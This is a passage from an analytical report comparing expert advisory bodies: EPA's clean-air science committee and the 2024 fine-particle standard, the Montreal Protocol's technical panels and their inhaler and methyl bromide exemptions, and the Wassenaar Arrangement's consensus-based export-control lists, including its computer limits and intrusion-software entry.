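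The committee that Regan appointed, by contrast, agreed unanimously in 2022 that 12 was too high. Its majority recommended 8 to 10, the same range the independent panel had given. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks because the committee's chair, Lianne Sheppard, and some of the specialists who advised her had sat on the independent panel.

The evidence had also changed. In May 2022, EPA published a supplement to its science assessment, with newer studies that better accounted for other possible causes of illness. One of the two members who had served on both committees had supported the annual fine-particle limit of 12 micrograms per cubic meter in 2019 and now found it inadequate. The D.C. Circuit cited this member's change of view when it accepted EPA's explanation for changing course. The new studies may have persuaded the member, but the member also had five new colleagues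 and a restored panel of specialists, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Ozone makes a cleaner comparison, because the science hardly changed between the two committees. In 2020 the committee under Cox divided over the limit of 70 ppb, and some members were content to keep it. EPA kept it that December. Regan's EPA then reopened the decision on the existing scientific record, and in 2023 all but one member of the new committee recommended 55 to 60 ppb. EPA began a full new review instead of acting on this advice.

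Administrators also reached different numbers because they used the studies differently. Each large study of particles reports the average concentration its subjects breathed. In 2020 the administrator averaged these averages across American studies that relied on air monitors and got 13.5 µg/m³, so a limit of 12 looked cautious. In 2024 the administrator set the limit at 9, just below the lowest average in the key American studies, 9.3. The study that reported 9.3 was new, so both the evidence and the rule for using it had changed. But the rule was a choice about how much harm to risk, which the 1983 committee of the National Research Council would have called risk management.

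The comparisons show that whoever appoints the members can change the recommended limit, by up to four micrograms per cubic meter for fine particles. EPA estimates that lowering that limit from 12 to 9 would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths a year. The comparisons don't show which panel was right. No administrator chose members at random, and some appointees had well-known views, so we can't infer from the changes what a neutral committee would have recommended. The committees differed in more than opinion. Cox's committee told Wheeler in writing that it lacked expertise, which no other committee in this comparison did.

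The 2006 dispute came before wholesale replacement of the committee's members began. Henderson's panel, working under President George W. Bush, voted 20 to 2 for advice that his EPA administrator did not want. The dispute shows that experts chosen in the ordinary way could disagree with the government that had appointed them.

### The reset of January 2025

On the evening of 28 January 2025, a week into President Trump's second term, EPA dismissed all the committee's members by email. Michigan Public's *Why members of two of EPA's influential science advisory committees were let go* quotes an agency spokesman saying the move "seeks to reverse the politicization" of the committee under Biden. Barbara Turpin, an air pollution scientist at the University of North Carolina and one of the dismissed members, said she was disappointed but not surprised. The committee had been starting work on the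 new ozone review. In March EPA called for nominations to the committee on the same day it announced a long list of deregulatory plans.

The seats stayed empty for more than thirteen months. On 9 March 2026 the administrator, Lee Zeldin, again named Cox as chairman, according to EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* (2026). Young, who had sued with Cox, also got a seat. The other members are an eye doctor from Colorado, two employees of state environmental agencies, in Texas and Indiana, and one employee each from Nucor, a steelmaker, and Orion Engineered Carbons, which makes carbon black for tyres. Zeldin said the committee would give rigorous, independent advice, and that the two state officials would give a stronger voice to the agencies that carry out the standards.

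That is a reasonable aim, and the law reserves a seat for the states. But Indiana and the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which employs one of the members, are asking the Supreme Court to overturn the 2024 particle standard. An administrator who wanted to be seen as neutral could have chosen officials from other states.

The new committee held its first public meeting on 22 July 2026. The Environmental Protection Network, an association of former EPA staff, had asked beforehand for specialist panels on lead, ozone and nitrogen dioxide, the three pollutants under review. It reminded the members what had happened the last time a seven-member committee worked without such panels. *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits* (Borst, 2026) reported that some of the dismissed scientists regrouped that same week as the Independent Clean Air Scientific Advisory Group. The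 group is sponsored by the Network and the Union of Concerned Scientists, and plans to do the same job as the official committee. As with the panel of 2019, EPA need not respond to its findings, but litigants can cite them if they submit them to EPA while a rule is open for comment.

### The 2024 particle standard

Zeldin had also announced in March 2025 that EPA would reconsider the annual limit of 9. It was one of 31 deregulatory actions he listed that day, according to H-GAC's *RAQPAC Meeting Summary* (2026), the minutes of a regional air quality committee in Houston. To raise the limit in the ordinary way, EPA would have issued a new rule after getting advice from the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee and public comment, and given written reasons for any departure from the committee's advice.

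In November 2025 EPA tried a shorter way to remove the 2024 standard. It stopped defending the standard in court and joined the industry groups and 25 states that had challenged it. Wright, an Arkansas lawyer, quotes the filing, in which EPA "confesses error" and asks the judges to strike down the rule before a February 2026 deadline for listing the areas that breach it. EPA also told the court that any future rulemaking was irrelevant. If the judges had agreed, the limit would have gone back to 12 without any advice from the committee, which had no members at that point, and EPA would not have had to explain why it rejected the committee's 2022 advice.

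On 26 June 2026, the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld EPA's 2024 fine particulate standard. EPA and the challengers had argued that the law allows an early revision only after a "thorough review" of all the science, and that the 2024 rule rested on a narrower one. The judges held that this requirement applies to the regular five-year review, not to revisions in between. They also found that EPA had explained its change of position in 2024 by citing new studies, a reweighing of older ones and the committee's unanimous view that the earlier limit of 12 micrograms per cubic meter was inadequate. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* describes the ruling as a refusal to let the government change a regulation without following a valid procedure.

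The ruling also lets the present administration revise the particle standard early without a thorough review, as Brittany Pemberton of the law firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out. EPA would still need evidence and reasons, and would have to respond to the committee's advice. But if Cox's committee recommended a higher limit, EPA could cite that advice in its favour. The lawyer at Foley Hoag suspects that if every administration replaces the committee, courts may start to doubt its objectivity and give its advice less weight. No court has yet done so. In the June case the judges noted that the states had not accused the committee of improper motives.

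The states petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that the evidence becomes less certain and the costs rise as limits fall, so EPA should have to do its most careful review before lowering one. The D.C. Circuit had answered this argument by observing that a full review of studies unlikely to affect the result would delay a new limit without improving it. The states also want the agency to weigh cost and feasibility when deciding whether to revise a standard early. Business groups filed a similar petition on 28 August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

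Meanwhile EPA had missed its February deadline to list the areas that breach the standard, which states need before they can write clean-up plans. Seventeen health, community and environmental groups sued in April (*Coalition Sues Trump EPA for Failure to Implement Life-Saving National Soot Standard*, 2026), and in July a federal judge in California ordered the agency to finish the list by 6 February 2027. The limit of 9 was still in force as of mid-November, according to Jones (2026) in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*.

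## Ozone-depleting substances since 1987: the Montreal Protocol's technical panels and their exemptions

On the American air quality committee, members with industry ties drew accusations of bias. The panels that advise the Montreal Protocol's members have included industry engineers from the start, and many governments regarded that as a strength. The Protocol controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Its main targets in 1987 were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and cleaning solvents. The original treaty required developed countries to cut CFCs by only half by the end of the century. The members soon set much stricter limits, largely because they could do so without negotiating a new treaty each time.

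### From a panel's report to a binding cut

Article 6 of the Protocol requires its member states to have experts assess the control measures at least every four years. Three panels now do this. One covers atmospheric science, and another covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), judges whether the users of a chemical can manage without it, how soon and at what cost. Committees of specialists work under TEAP on particular uses, such as refrigeration, foams and firefighting.

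In a 2016 paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Jack Schick, a former American climate negotiator, counted 18 members from 12 countries on the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, drawn from industry, government and universities. Governments cannot change the panel's reports, but they can change the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers, which Schick considered a weakness.

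The parties can then tighten the limit on any chemical the treaty already covers, a step called an **adjustment**. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, the treaty text as the Protocol's UN office publishes it, gives the procedure:

1. The parties base the proposal on the panels' assessments, and the secretariat sends it to all of them at least six months before they meet.
2. At the meeting they make every effort to reach consensus.
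3. If that fails, they may vote "as a last resort". The proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting.
4. The UN notifies every party of the decision, which normally takes effect six months later and binds them all.

Suppose 150 countries vote, 110 of them developing and 40 developed. The proposal needs 100 votes, and the developing countries could supply all of them. It would still fail unless at least 21 developed countries agreed.

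The 1987 text instead required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the heaviest users the most power. An amendment published by the Ozone Secretariat replaced that condition with the two separate majorities. The parties agreed to it in London in 1990, when they were trying to persuade China and India to join.

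The parties have made all their adjustments by consensus so far. The possibility of a vote probably still matters, because a country that holds out knows that the others could outvote it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no such option, so a single country can block a decision.

The Copenhagen adjustment of 1992 shows how quickly the procedure can work. In 1990 the parties had agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000. In late 1991 the science panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live, in spring and summer as well as winter. TEAP reported that developed countries could eliminate nearly all CFC use by the mid-1990s. In November 1992 the parties moved the end date up to 1 January 1996 and required a three-quarters cut by 1994. They set an end date two years earlier for halons, the gases used in fire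 extinguishers. According to the 1993 *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, these changes were binding on all parties from 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting.

The same meeting added new chemicals to the treaty, including the pesticide methyl bromide, by an amendment that countries had to ratify. The amendment took effect in June 1994, but China and India did not accept it until 2003. Controls on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, took longer. Small island states proposed them in 2009, the parties agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016, and about 25 countries had still not ratified it at the start of 2026.

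A country that dislikes an adjustment can leave the treaty on a year's notice. But the Protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so leaving would be expensive.

### What industry engineers knew

In the late 1980s, regulators knew roughly how many tons of CFCs factories made, but much less about whether a circuit-board plant or an airline could stop using them. They had good reason to distrust the chemical makers, who had spent years arguing that substitutes did not exist.

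The engineers on TEAP's committees came mostly from companies that bought these chemicals. Electronics makers used CFC-113 to wash soldering residue off circuit boards, partly because American military specifications required it. Engineers at firms such as AT&T and Nortel had tested water-based cleaners and a solvent made from orange peel. They also found that some solders left so little residue that the boards needed no cleaning. An official who had read only the military specification would have concluded that CFC-113 was indispensable.

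Fire engineers knew that much of the halon reaching the atmosphere came from testing, training and leaks, and little from fighting fires. Building owners could therefore cut emissions sharply by testing their fire-suppression systems without discharging the gas. Halon already in cylinders could supply the few users, such as aircraft operators, that had no good alternative.

The panel's estimates of what was feasible rose quickly. In 1989 its predecessor thought developed countries could cut CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000, and two years later TEAP thought they could nearly eliminate them by the mid-1990s. Edward Parson, a policy scholar, argued in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the assessments helped cause this change. Companies sent good engineers to the panel because they could learn what other firms had tried. The engineers reported that larger cuts were possible, and governments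 required them. The stricter deadlines created a bigger market for substitutes, so the next report could be more optimistic.

It is hard to tell how much the panel sped up the phase-out. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. In *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, published by the Geneva foundation GESDA, Adil Najam, a scholar of environmental diplomacy, says the American and European producers saw an advantage in regulation. These producers faced competition on CFCs from new factories in countries such as India and Mexico, but had a head start on the substitutes. Firms with that incentive would probably have supported an early end date without any panel. But to set a single date for all uses, somebody had to know which were easy to end and which were hard, and the producers could not tell governments that.

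The arrangement also carried a risk, because governments relied on members to say whether an alternative worked, and those members' employers could gain from a favourable report. Ans Kolk, a business scholar, told GESDA that negotiators need people from industry but must distinguish "genuine technical information from lobbying or stalling". The distinction was fairly easy to make for circuit boards, because a company that claimed it could not stop using CFC-113 had to explain why its competitors could. It became harder when the parties began granting exemptions.

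### CFC inhalers, 1996 to 2016

The Copenhagen meeting also created an exemption for uses that could not end on time. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use qualified as an **essential use** only if it was necessary for health or safety, or "critical for the functioning of society", and if there was no feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment.

A use that passed both tests qualified for new production only if the user had taken all economically feasible steps to reduce use and emissions, and if existing stocks were too small or too poor in quality. On TEAP's advice, the parties allowed developed countries no new halon production for 1994 because the existing stock in cylinders was enough.

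The case for exempting asthma inhalers was much stronger. A metered-dose inhaler sprays a measured amount of medicine into the lungs with a pressurised propellant, which in the early 1990s was CFC. People could die without the medicine. The main replacement propellant, an HFC, did not mix with the old formulations in the same way, so companies had to redesign the valves, change the ingredients and run clinical trials as if for a new drug.

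China and Russia were still applying for exemptions for 2014, and their applications show how the procedure worked. Governments had to nominate a use at least nine months before the meeting that would decide on it, which meant by about January for a meeting in October 2013. TEAP's medical committee then examined which drugs the inhalers contained, how much CFC the makers needed, and what stocks and substitutes were available. It had to report at least three months before the meeting. A working group of all the parties discussed the report, and the parties made the final decision.

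The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXV/2* allowed China 235.05 tonnes of CFCs and Russia 212 tonnes. The panel had found that satisfactory alternatives existed for some of the medicines. The parties noted "with concern" that Russia was late in converting its factories. They asked both countries to consider using stockpiles first, and all governments to consider banning the launch of new CFC inhalers. Russia had said it would not apply again.

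These amounts were small by then. The United States alone had allocated 1,820 tonnes for 2005, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005). A CFC-free version of salbutamol, the most common asthma drug, had been on sale there since 1996. A 2003 decision published by the Ozone Secretariat cites TEAP's finding that new inhalers would not take over the market without domestic regulation. Old inhalers were cheap, and doctors had no reason to switch a patient who was doing well.

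American regulators banned CFC salbutamol inhalers from the end of 2008. The replacements were under patent, whereas the old inhalers had been sold as cheap generics. Anupam Jena and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2015 that American patients' average out-of-pocket payment per prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to about $25 just after the ban. TEAP had advised on whether alternatives were economically feasible, but that test did not protect patients from higher prices in a country where drug companies could set their own.

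Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, and several had their own inhaler factories. In 2006 the parties adopted a decision on the difficulties these manufacturers faced, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on UN environmental talks. *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* (2016), from APCTT, a UN technology centre for Asia and the Pacific, reports that more than 98 per cent of CFC use in inhalers had ended by 2016, twenty years into the exemption, and that the rest was due to end that year.

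Besides inhalers, essential uses included solid rocket motors. TEAP's *Progress Report* (2004) recommended continuing an exemption for methyl chloroform, a solvent that American manufacturers used in the motors.

### Methyl bromide and the strawberry growers

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills almost everything in soil, including worms, fungi and weed seeds. Before planting strawberries, tomatoes or peppers, growers inject it into the ground and cover the field with plastic sheeting. Some of the gas escapes, and its bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, atom for atom, than the chlorine in CFCs.

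The parties tightened the limits on methyl bromide twice by adjustment. In 1995, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* limited developed countries to half their 1991 consumption from 2005 and required them to end consumption in 2010. In 1997 the parties moved that deadline forward to 2005 and gave developing countries until 2015. To get agreement, they also allowed exemptions for "uses agreed by them to be critical uses", in the words of the Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

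At the same 1997 meeting, the parties defined a **critical use** in Decision IX/6. A government applying for an exemption had to determine that losing methyl bromide would cause a "significant market disruption", and that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative suited to their crops and circumstances. As with essential uses, growers also had to reduce emissions and use existing stocks, and governments had to show they were working on alternatives.

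The critical-use test for methyl bromide is weaker than the 1992 essential-use test. Under the 1992 test, a use such as inhalers had to be necessary for health or for the functioning of society. The methyl bromide test replaced that condition with a lower one, that losing the fumigant would cause a "significant market disruption", for example in strawberries. Nobody defined "significant" or said how large the market had to be, and the applying government made the initial judgement. Alternatives also had to suit the grower's own circumstances, so a fumigant that worked in Spain did not rule out an exemption for California, where the soil, slopes and pesticide rules were different.

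The United States, the largest user of methyl bromide, asked for about 39 per cent of its 1991 consumption for 2005, when use was supposed to end. European governments, whose growers had cut their own use faster, thought this was far too much. The parties failed to agree in Nairobi in November 2003, so they held a special meeting in Montreal the following March. They allowed American growers to use about 8,900 tonnes, or 35 per cent of the 1991 level, but capped new production and imports at 30 per cent, with the rest to come from stocks. A later decision raised the American total for 2005 to about 9,550 tonnes, of the roughly 10,750 it had requested in total.

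The size of the stocks made the American case harder to defend. EPA later disclosed that companies held about 13,000 tonnes at the end of 2004, more than the entire exemption for 2005. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued over the allowance, and in 2006 a federal court held that the parties' exemption decisions did not legally bind the agency.

TEAP's methyl bromide committee reviewed each application and could recommend less than a government wanted. It looked at trial results for alternatives and compared the requested dose with a standard one. Plastic film that traps the gas lets growers use less of it. If a growers' association requested 30 grams per square metre on 1,000 hectares, or 300 tonnes, the committee would apply a standard dose of 20 grams under better film and recommend 200 tonnes. It could therefore reduce a request without judging how important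 the crop was.

Exemptions shrank steadily. The parties granted the United States about 3,200 tonnes for 2010 and about 235 for 2016, less than 1 per cent of its 1991 consumption. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/6*, on exemptions for 2015 and 2016, records "significant reductions" in the amounts many parties requested. The United States has not applied since. By the early 2020s only a handful of countries still applied, mostly for a few tonnes to a few tens of tonnes each.

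A separate exclusion remains much larger. The treaty does not count methyl bromide used for quarantine, such as fumigating timber before shipping, or for some other treatments just before export. Countries have used roughly 10,000 tonnes a year this way. They do not have to apply for the exclusion, so no committee can reduce the amount.

### Did the growers capture the committee?

Brian Gareau, a sociologist who attended the negotiations, thought the growers had too much influence. In *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), he argued that governments had acted on precaution with CFCs but had since begun to protect the market position of particular producers. In his account, American delegates used evidence from California's strawberry industry to cast doubt on alternatives that worked elsewhere, and the technical committee, some of whose members had ties to growers or fumigant suppliers, lent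 these arguments scientific authority.

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre gave part of the explanation in a 2000 article, before the exemptions began. She argued that the Protocol's success with CFCs depended on unusual conditions and would not transfer easily to other problems. The largest CFC makers also sold the substitutes, while strawberry growers would earn nothing from the methyl bromide phase-out, and many expected smaller harvests and higher costs.

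The committee's defenders replied that only people who had grown or fumigated these crops could tell whether an alternative would work in a given soil. They also noted that its members included government and university researchers, that it often recommended less than governments had asked for, and that the parties made the final decision. The fall from 9,550 tonnes to 235 in eleven years suggests that the committee did not simply do what growers wanted.

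The size of an exemption is a better guide to capture than how long it lasted. Weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone, the American methyl bromide exemption for 2005 was about three times the size of the American inhaler exemption for that year, and the need for it was much less pressing. The inhaler exemption lasted longer, but hardly anyone calls it capture.

Much of the growers' influence probably came before the committee saw the application. American officials compiled it, relied on growers for data about yields and costs, and decided what counted as market disruption. A committee with no industry members would have received the same application. It could have questioned the data more sharply, but the growers would still have had a strong case under the loose wording of Decision IX/6.

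The parties changed the rules on conflicts of interest. In 2004, after the dispute over the first exemptions, they set detailed working procedures for the methyl bromide committee. In 2012 they adopted new terms of reference for TEAP and all its committees, with a code of conduct. Members now disclose their interests every year, and those with a conflict can be excluded from the relevant work. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/20* of 2023 still treats the 2012 terms as governing.

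These reforms still allow industry employees to serve. They address cases where a member might profit from a particular recommendation, but they can't do much about a member's general sympathy for a trade they have worked in. Leadership turnover has also been slow. In 2025, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties extended the terms of the methyl bromide committee's two co-chairs, Marta Pizano of Colombia and Ian Porter of Australia, who had both led it since the 2000s.

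### The panels in 2026

The parties met in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026, ten years after they had agreed there to reduce HFCs. The hardest negotiation was over money. Rich countries pay into a fund that helps developing ones replace controlled chemicals, and TEAP estimates how much it will need. The panel's estimate for 2027–2029 was between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reported that governments agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new and the rest was left over from earlier years.

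That is little more than half of TEAP's lowest estimate. Governments had some reason to doubt it. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they pointed out at a preparatory meeting in July that the fund had not spent a significant part of the nearly $1 billion agreed for the previous period, and they asked for more accurate estimates. TEAP responded with a new tool that showed more of its calculations. Unlike an adjustment, a funding decision doesn't have to be based on an expert assessment, and donor governments have an interest in a lower figure.

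At Kigali, the parties also cut back the panel's work. In 2025 they had postponed a decision on TEAP's organisation, according to IISD, a research institute that follows the talks. They now agreed to restructure the medical and chemicals committee, which they had formed by merging two older committees as the work on inhalers wound down. The methyl bromide and foams committees will report only every two years unless the parties need something sooner, and some committees will meet in person less often. A smaller workload makes sense now that so few methyl bromide applications remain.

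Halons, by contrast, are back on the agenda. IISD reported that the July meeting considered the continued use of halon 1301, which civil aircraft still carry to put out engine fires. The gas comes from stocks that countries stopped adding to decades ago, and the parties' reasons for refusing an exemption in 1993 hold only while those stocks last.

The panels also compare what governments report with atmospheric measurements. In 2018 scientists found that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. A similar gap now exists for HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that factories create as a by-product when they make a common refrigerant. At Kigali the science panel and TEAP reported that the gap was still large. The parties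 asked the science panel for further analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements, though sharing is voluntary. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few, or on how to strengthen licensing and combat illegal trade.

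## Dual-use technology lists since 1996: the Wassenaar Arrangement and the single veto

The 42 member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement change their common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, such as lasers, machine tools and computers, only by consensus. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the arrangement has no last-resort vote.

### A successor to COCOM

During the Cold War the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country needed the others' consent, so any of them could stop the sale. In November 1993 the 17 members agreed to end COCOM, which closed in March 1994. They kept using its lists while they negotiated a replacement, and in September 1995 they let Russia join the negotiations, although the Soviet Union had been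 COCOM's main target.

COCOM's replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members and was named after the suburb of The Hague where they had reached agreement. It has no treaty, and its founding text, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), leaves each export to the "sole responsibility" of the exporting state. One member may approve a sale that another has refused. For the more sensitive items, the approving member must tell the others within 60 days if the refusal was in the past three years. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it would have to consult the member that refused before approving the sale. COCOM's members could veto one another's sales, while Wassenaar's can veto only changes to the lists and other collective decisions.

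Russia and Ukraine qualified even the promise to control everything on the lists, adding a footnote that calls the dual-use list a "reference list" to help in selecting goods. France was also party to the footnote until 2009.

### The yearly path to a new entry

A government starts the process by proposing a new entry. The Experts Group, technical specialists from the member governments, argues over the wording and the numbers at meetings in Vienna during the year. The General Working Group handles policy questions. The plenary of all members normally meets in December and adopts the changes, which each government then writes into its own law. Because every step works by consensus, an unresolved objection in the Experts Group will usually stop a proposal before ministers hear of it. A proposal that misses the December plenary waits a year. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from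 the Washington research institute CSIS, says adding a technology can take up to three years.

Members of the Experts Group know their subject, but they speak for governments, so they are not independent in the way JECFA's toxicologists are. Governments also take turns chairing the group. Its deliberations are confidential, so companies and universities usually see the final wording only after the plenary has adopted it.

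### How a computer limit goes out of date

Export officials wanted to stop hostile governments from getting computers that could help design nuclear weapons or break codes. They measured computing power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence above a set figure. A limit on computers differs from one on radiation because what counts as a powerful computer changes every year, while a dose of 20 millisieverts does the same damage today as it did in 1990.

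Ordinary computers soon reached the limit. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, with footage of tanks, because American rules classed it with supercomputers. At the time, the president could not raise the limit for some buyers without first giving Congress 180 days to review the change.

The table gives the limits in American rules. The limits up to 2002 applied to sales to countries such as China, India and Russia. Those from 2006 come from the general entry for computers, which follows the Wassenaar list.

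| Year | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops |
| 2011 | 1.5 weighted teraflops |
| 2014 | 8 weighted teraflops |
| 2017 | 29 weighted teraflops |

Wassenaar's members dropped MTOPS in December 2005. The measure had become a poor guide, partly because a buyer could link many small, unlisted computers into one large one. They replaced it with **adjusted peak performance** (APP), which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) defines as an adjusted peak rate of additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long. Scientific simulations need that precision. The adjustment multiplies the speed of an ordinary processor by 0.3 and that of a vector processor, a type built for long calculations on rows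 of numbers, by 0.9. Take a server with two ordinary processors, each capable of 2.5 trillion such operations a second:

2 × 2.5 × 0.3 = 1.5 weighted teraflops

That was twice the limit in 2006 and exactly at the limit in 2011. By 2017 the limit was nearly 20 times higher.

The limit became outdated under the new measure too, and it has since risen to 70. The experts raised it because such machines were on sale everywhere and a licence no longer kept them from anyone, not because anyone had shown that a machine harmful in 2006 was harmless in 2017. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, found that the government had not properly justified raising its limit to 190,000 MTOPS with an analysis of what a foreign military could do with the faster machines.

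APP also largely fails to measure the performance of AI chips. These chips get their speed from calculating with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and the formula doesn't count those operations. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2020, performs about 9.7 trillion 64-bit operations a second. Even at the higher weight, it scores under 9 weighted teraflops, an eighth of the present limit.

### Intrusion software, 2013 to 2017

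In December 2013 the members added an entry that caused the most public argument in Wassenaar's history. During the Arab uprisings, reporters and activists had found that repressive governments were using European surveillance products. Egyptians who entered state security offices in 2011 found a sales offer for FinFisher, spyware from the Anglo-German company Gamma. A French firm had supplied Libya with equipment to monitor the internet. Campaigners such as Privacy International pressed for export controls, and Britain proposed controls on spyware and France on systems for monitoring internet traffic.

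The drafters defined **intrusion software** as software that is designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They listed the systems that create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it. They left out the software itself because anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone would then have been carrying a controlled item.

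This described spyware well, but it also described much of what security researchers do. To prove that a flaw in a web browser is serious, a researcher writes an exploit, a short program that gets past the browser's protections and makes the browser run instructions supplied from outside. The explanation that goes with the exploit could count as technology for developing intrusion software. A researcher in Berlin who emailed it to the browser's maker in California might need an export licence.

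The lists exempted information in the public domain, but this favored the less responsible researchers. The exemption covered those who posted a flaw online, where criminals could also read it, but not those who told only the manufacturer so that it could repair the flaw first.

European law included the entry from the end of 2014. The American Commerce Department published its draft rule on 20 May 2015, and it was stricter than the Wassenaar text required. Exports to every destination except Canada would have needed a licence, and applications for products that could handle zero-day exploits, which use flaws the manufacturer doesn't yet know about, would have been refused by default. The department received nearly 300 comments, most of them hostile. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its security staff discuss flaws daily across many countries.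 Companies that sell penetration testing, in which a client pays to have its own systems attacked, saw that the rule covered their main tools. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it could not settle whether it needed a licence to take the winning exploits out of Japan.

The department had said that it did not mean to hinder research, but the text did not include that assurance. The department could withdraw the draft on its own, and did, but any change to the Wassenaar entry needed every member's agreement. In early 2016 the United States went back to Vienna to ask for one. It did not get what it wanted at that year's plenary, but it did in 2017, when members replaced the broad phrase about communicating with intrusion software with the narrower "command and control", excluded tools that only deliver authorised updates, and exempted technology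 exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyberattack. The United States put the entry into force in March 2022, more than eight years after agreeing to it.

In 2013 the Experts Group had people who understood export law and how spyware worked. It seems to have had nobody who reported software flaws for a living and would have asked whether the technology entry covered emailing a manufacturer about one. Public comment exposed that problem within two months, but only after the members had agreed, because Wassenaar had published no draft. The American delegation that won the 2017 changes included outside specialists, among them Katie Moussouris, who had set up programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws.

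The spyware entry did less to restrict the trade than its supporters had hoped. Governments could decide on each sale but were not obliged to refuse any. Hacking Team, a company in Milan, kept exporting under a general Italian licence until Italy revoked the licence in 2016, after leaked emails had revealed the company's customers.

### Russia's objections since 2022

The lists have continued to change since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated the entries on lasers, cameras and ceramic composites, and removed underwater lighting and some temperature sensors that they thought no longer mattered militarily. The laser changes mostly loosened controls.

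Members have failed to add entries on newer technology, such as quantum computers and the latest chip-making equipment. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) attributes this to a Russian veto on new dual-use listings since 2022, and SIPRI gives the same explanation for 2025. Because the meetings are confidential, outsiders depend on what other delegations choose to disclose. But the accounts agree and fit Russia's interest in keeping such goods on sale.

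Russia had also occasionally obstructed list changes earlier and habitually used information exchanges to gather intelligence, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). The other members can't remove Russia because the founding text contains no procedure for expulsion and, by CSIS's account, any attempt would need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia.

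South Korea chairs the arrangement in 2026. Its members were due to meet in Vienna in December and mark its 30th anniversary, but the chair does not appear to have issued a statement on the outcome by 4 December.

### National lists, then a European one

Governments that had agreed on the blocked entries started adopting them separately. France imposed controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors in February 2024, followed by Britain in March and Canada in June. In September the United States added similar items and offered a licensing exception for countries with equivalent controls. CSIS counted eleven countries that qualified for the exception for at least some of the 24 technologies.

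This was awkward for the European Union because goods move freely between member states. A company could ship a quantum component from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and a buyer could export it from there. An existing rule lets a member state require licences for items on another's national list, and the Commission publishes the lists together for that purpose, but no state has to use the rule.

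Article 17 of the EU's dual-use regulation allows the Commission to change the common list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the export control groups, or by treaty. In practice that had meant waiting for a group to reach consensus. In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission proposed another reading, in which the member states would make the commitments themselves. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The arrangement itself had not decided to control them, and one of the 27 states, Cyprus, is not a member of it.

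That is a generous reading of Article 17, but neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the national governments, objected within the two months allowed. The new list took effect on 15 November 2025. The additions are in a new 500 series, which includes quantum computers, chips that work at very low temperatures and high-performance computing chips. Britain adopted similar entries that December. Norway copies the EU list into its own rules, so it takes on the EU-only entries as well.

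The European Commission's power to amend the list ran for five years from 9 September 2021. The Commission asked for another five years in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), published that July. It adopted the next update, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, on 14 September, five days after the original term ended. The regulation was published on 19 November and took effect the next day. It is based on a second set of commitments, which the member states accepted on 15 April.

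### The chip limits of November 2026

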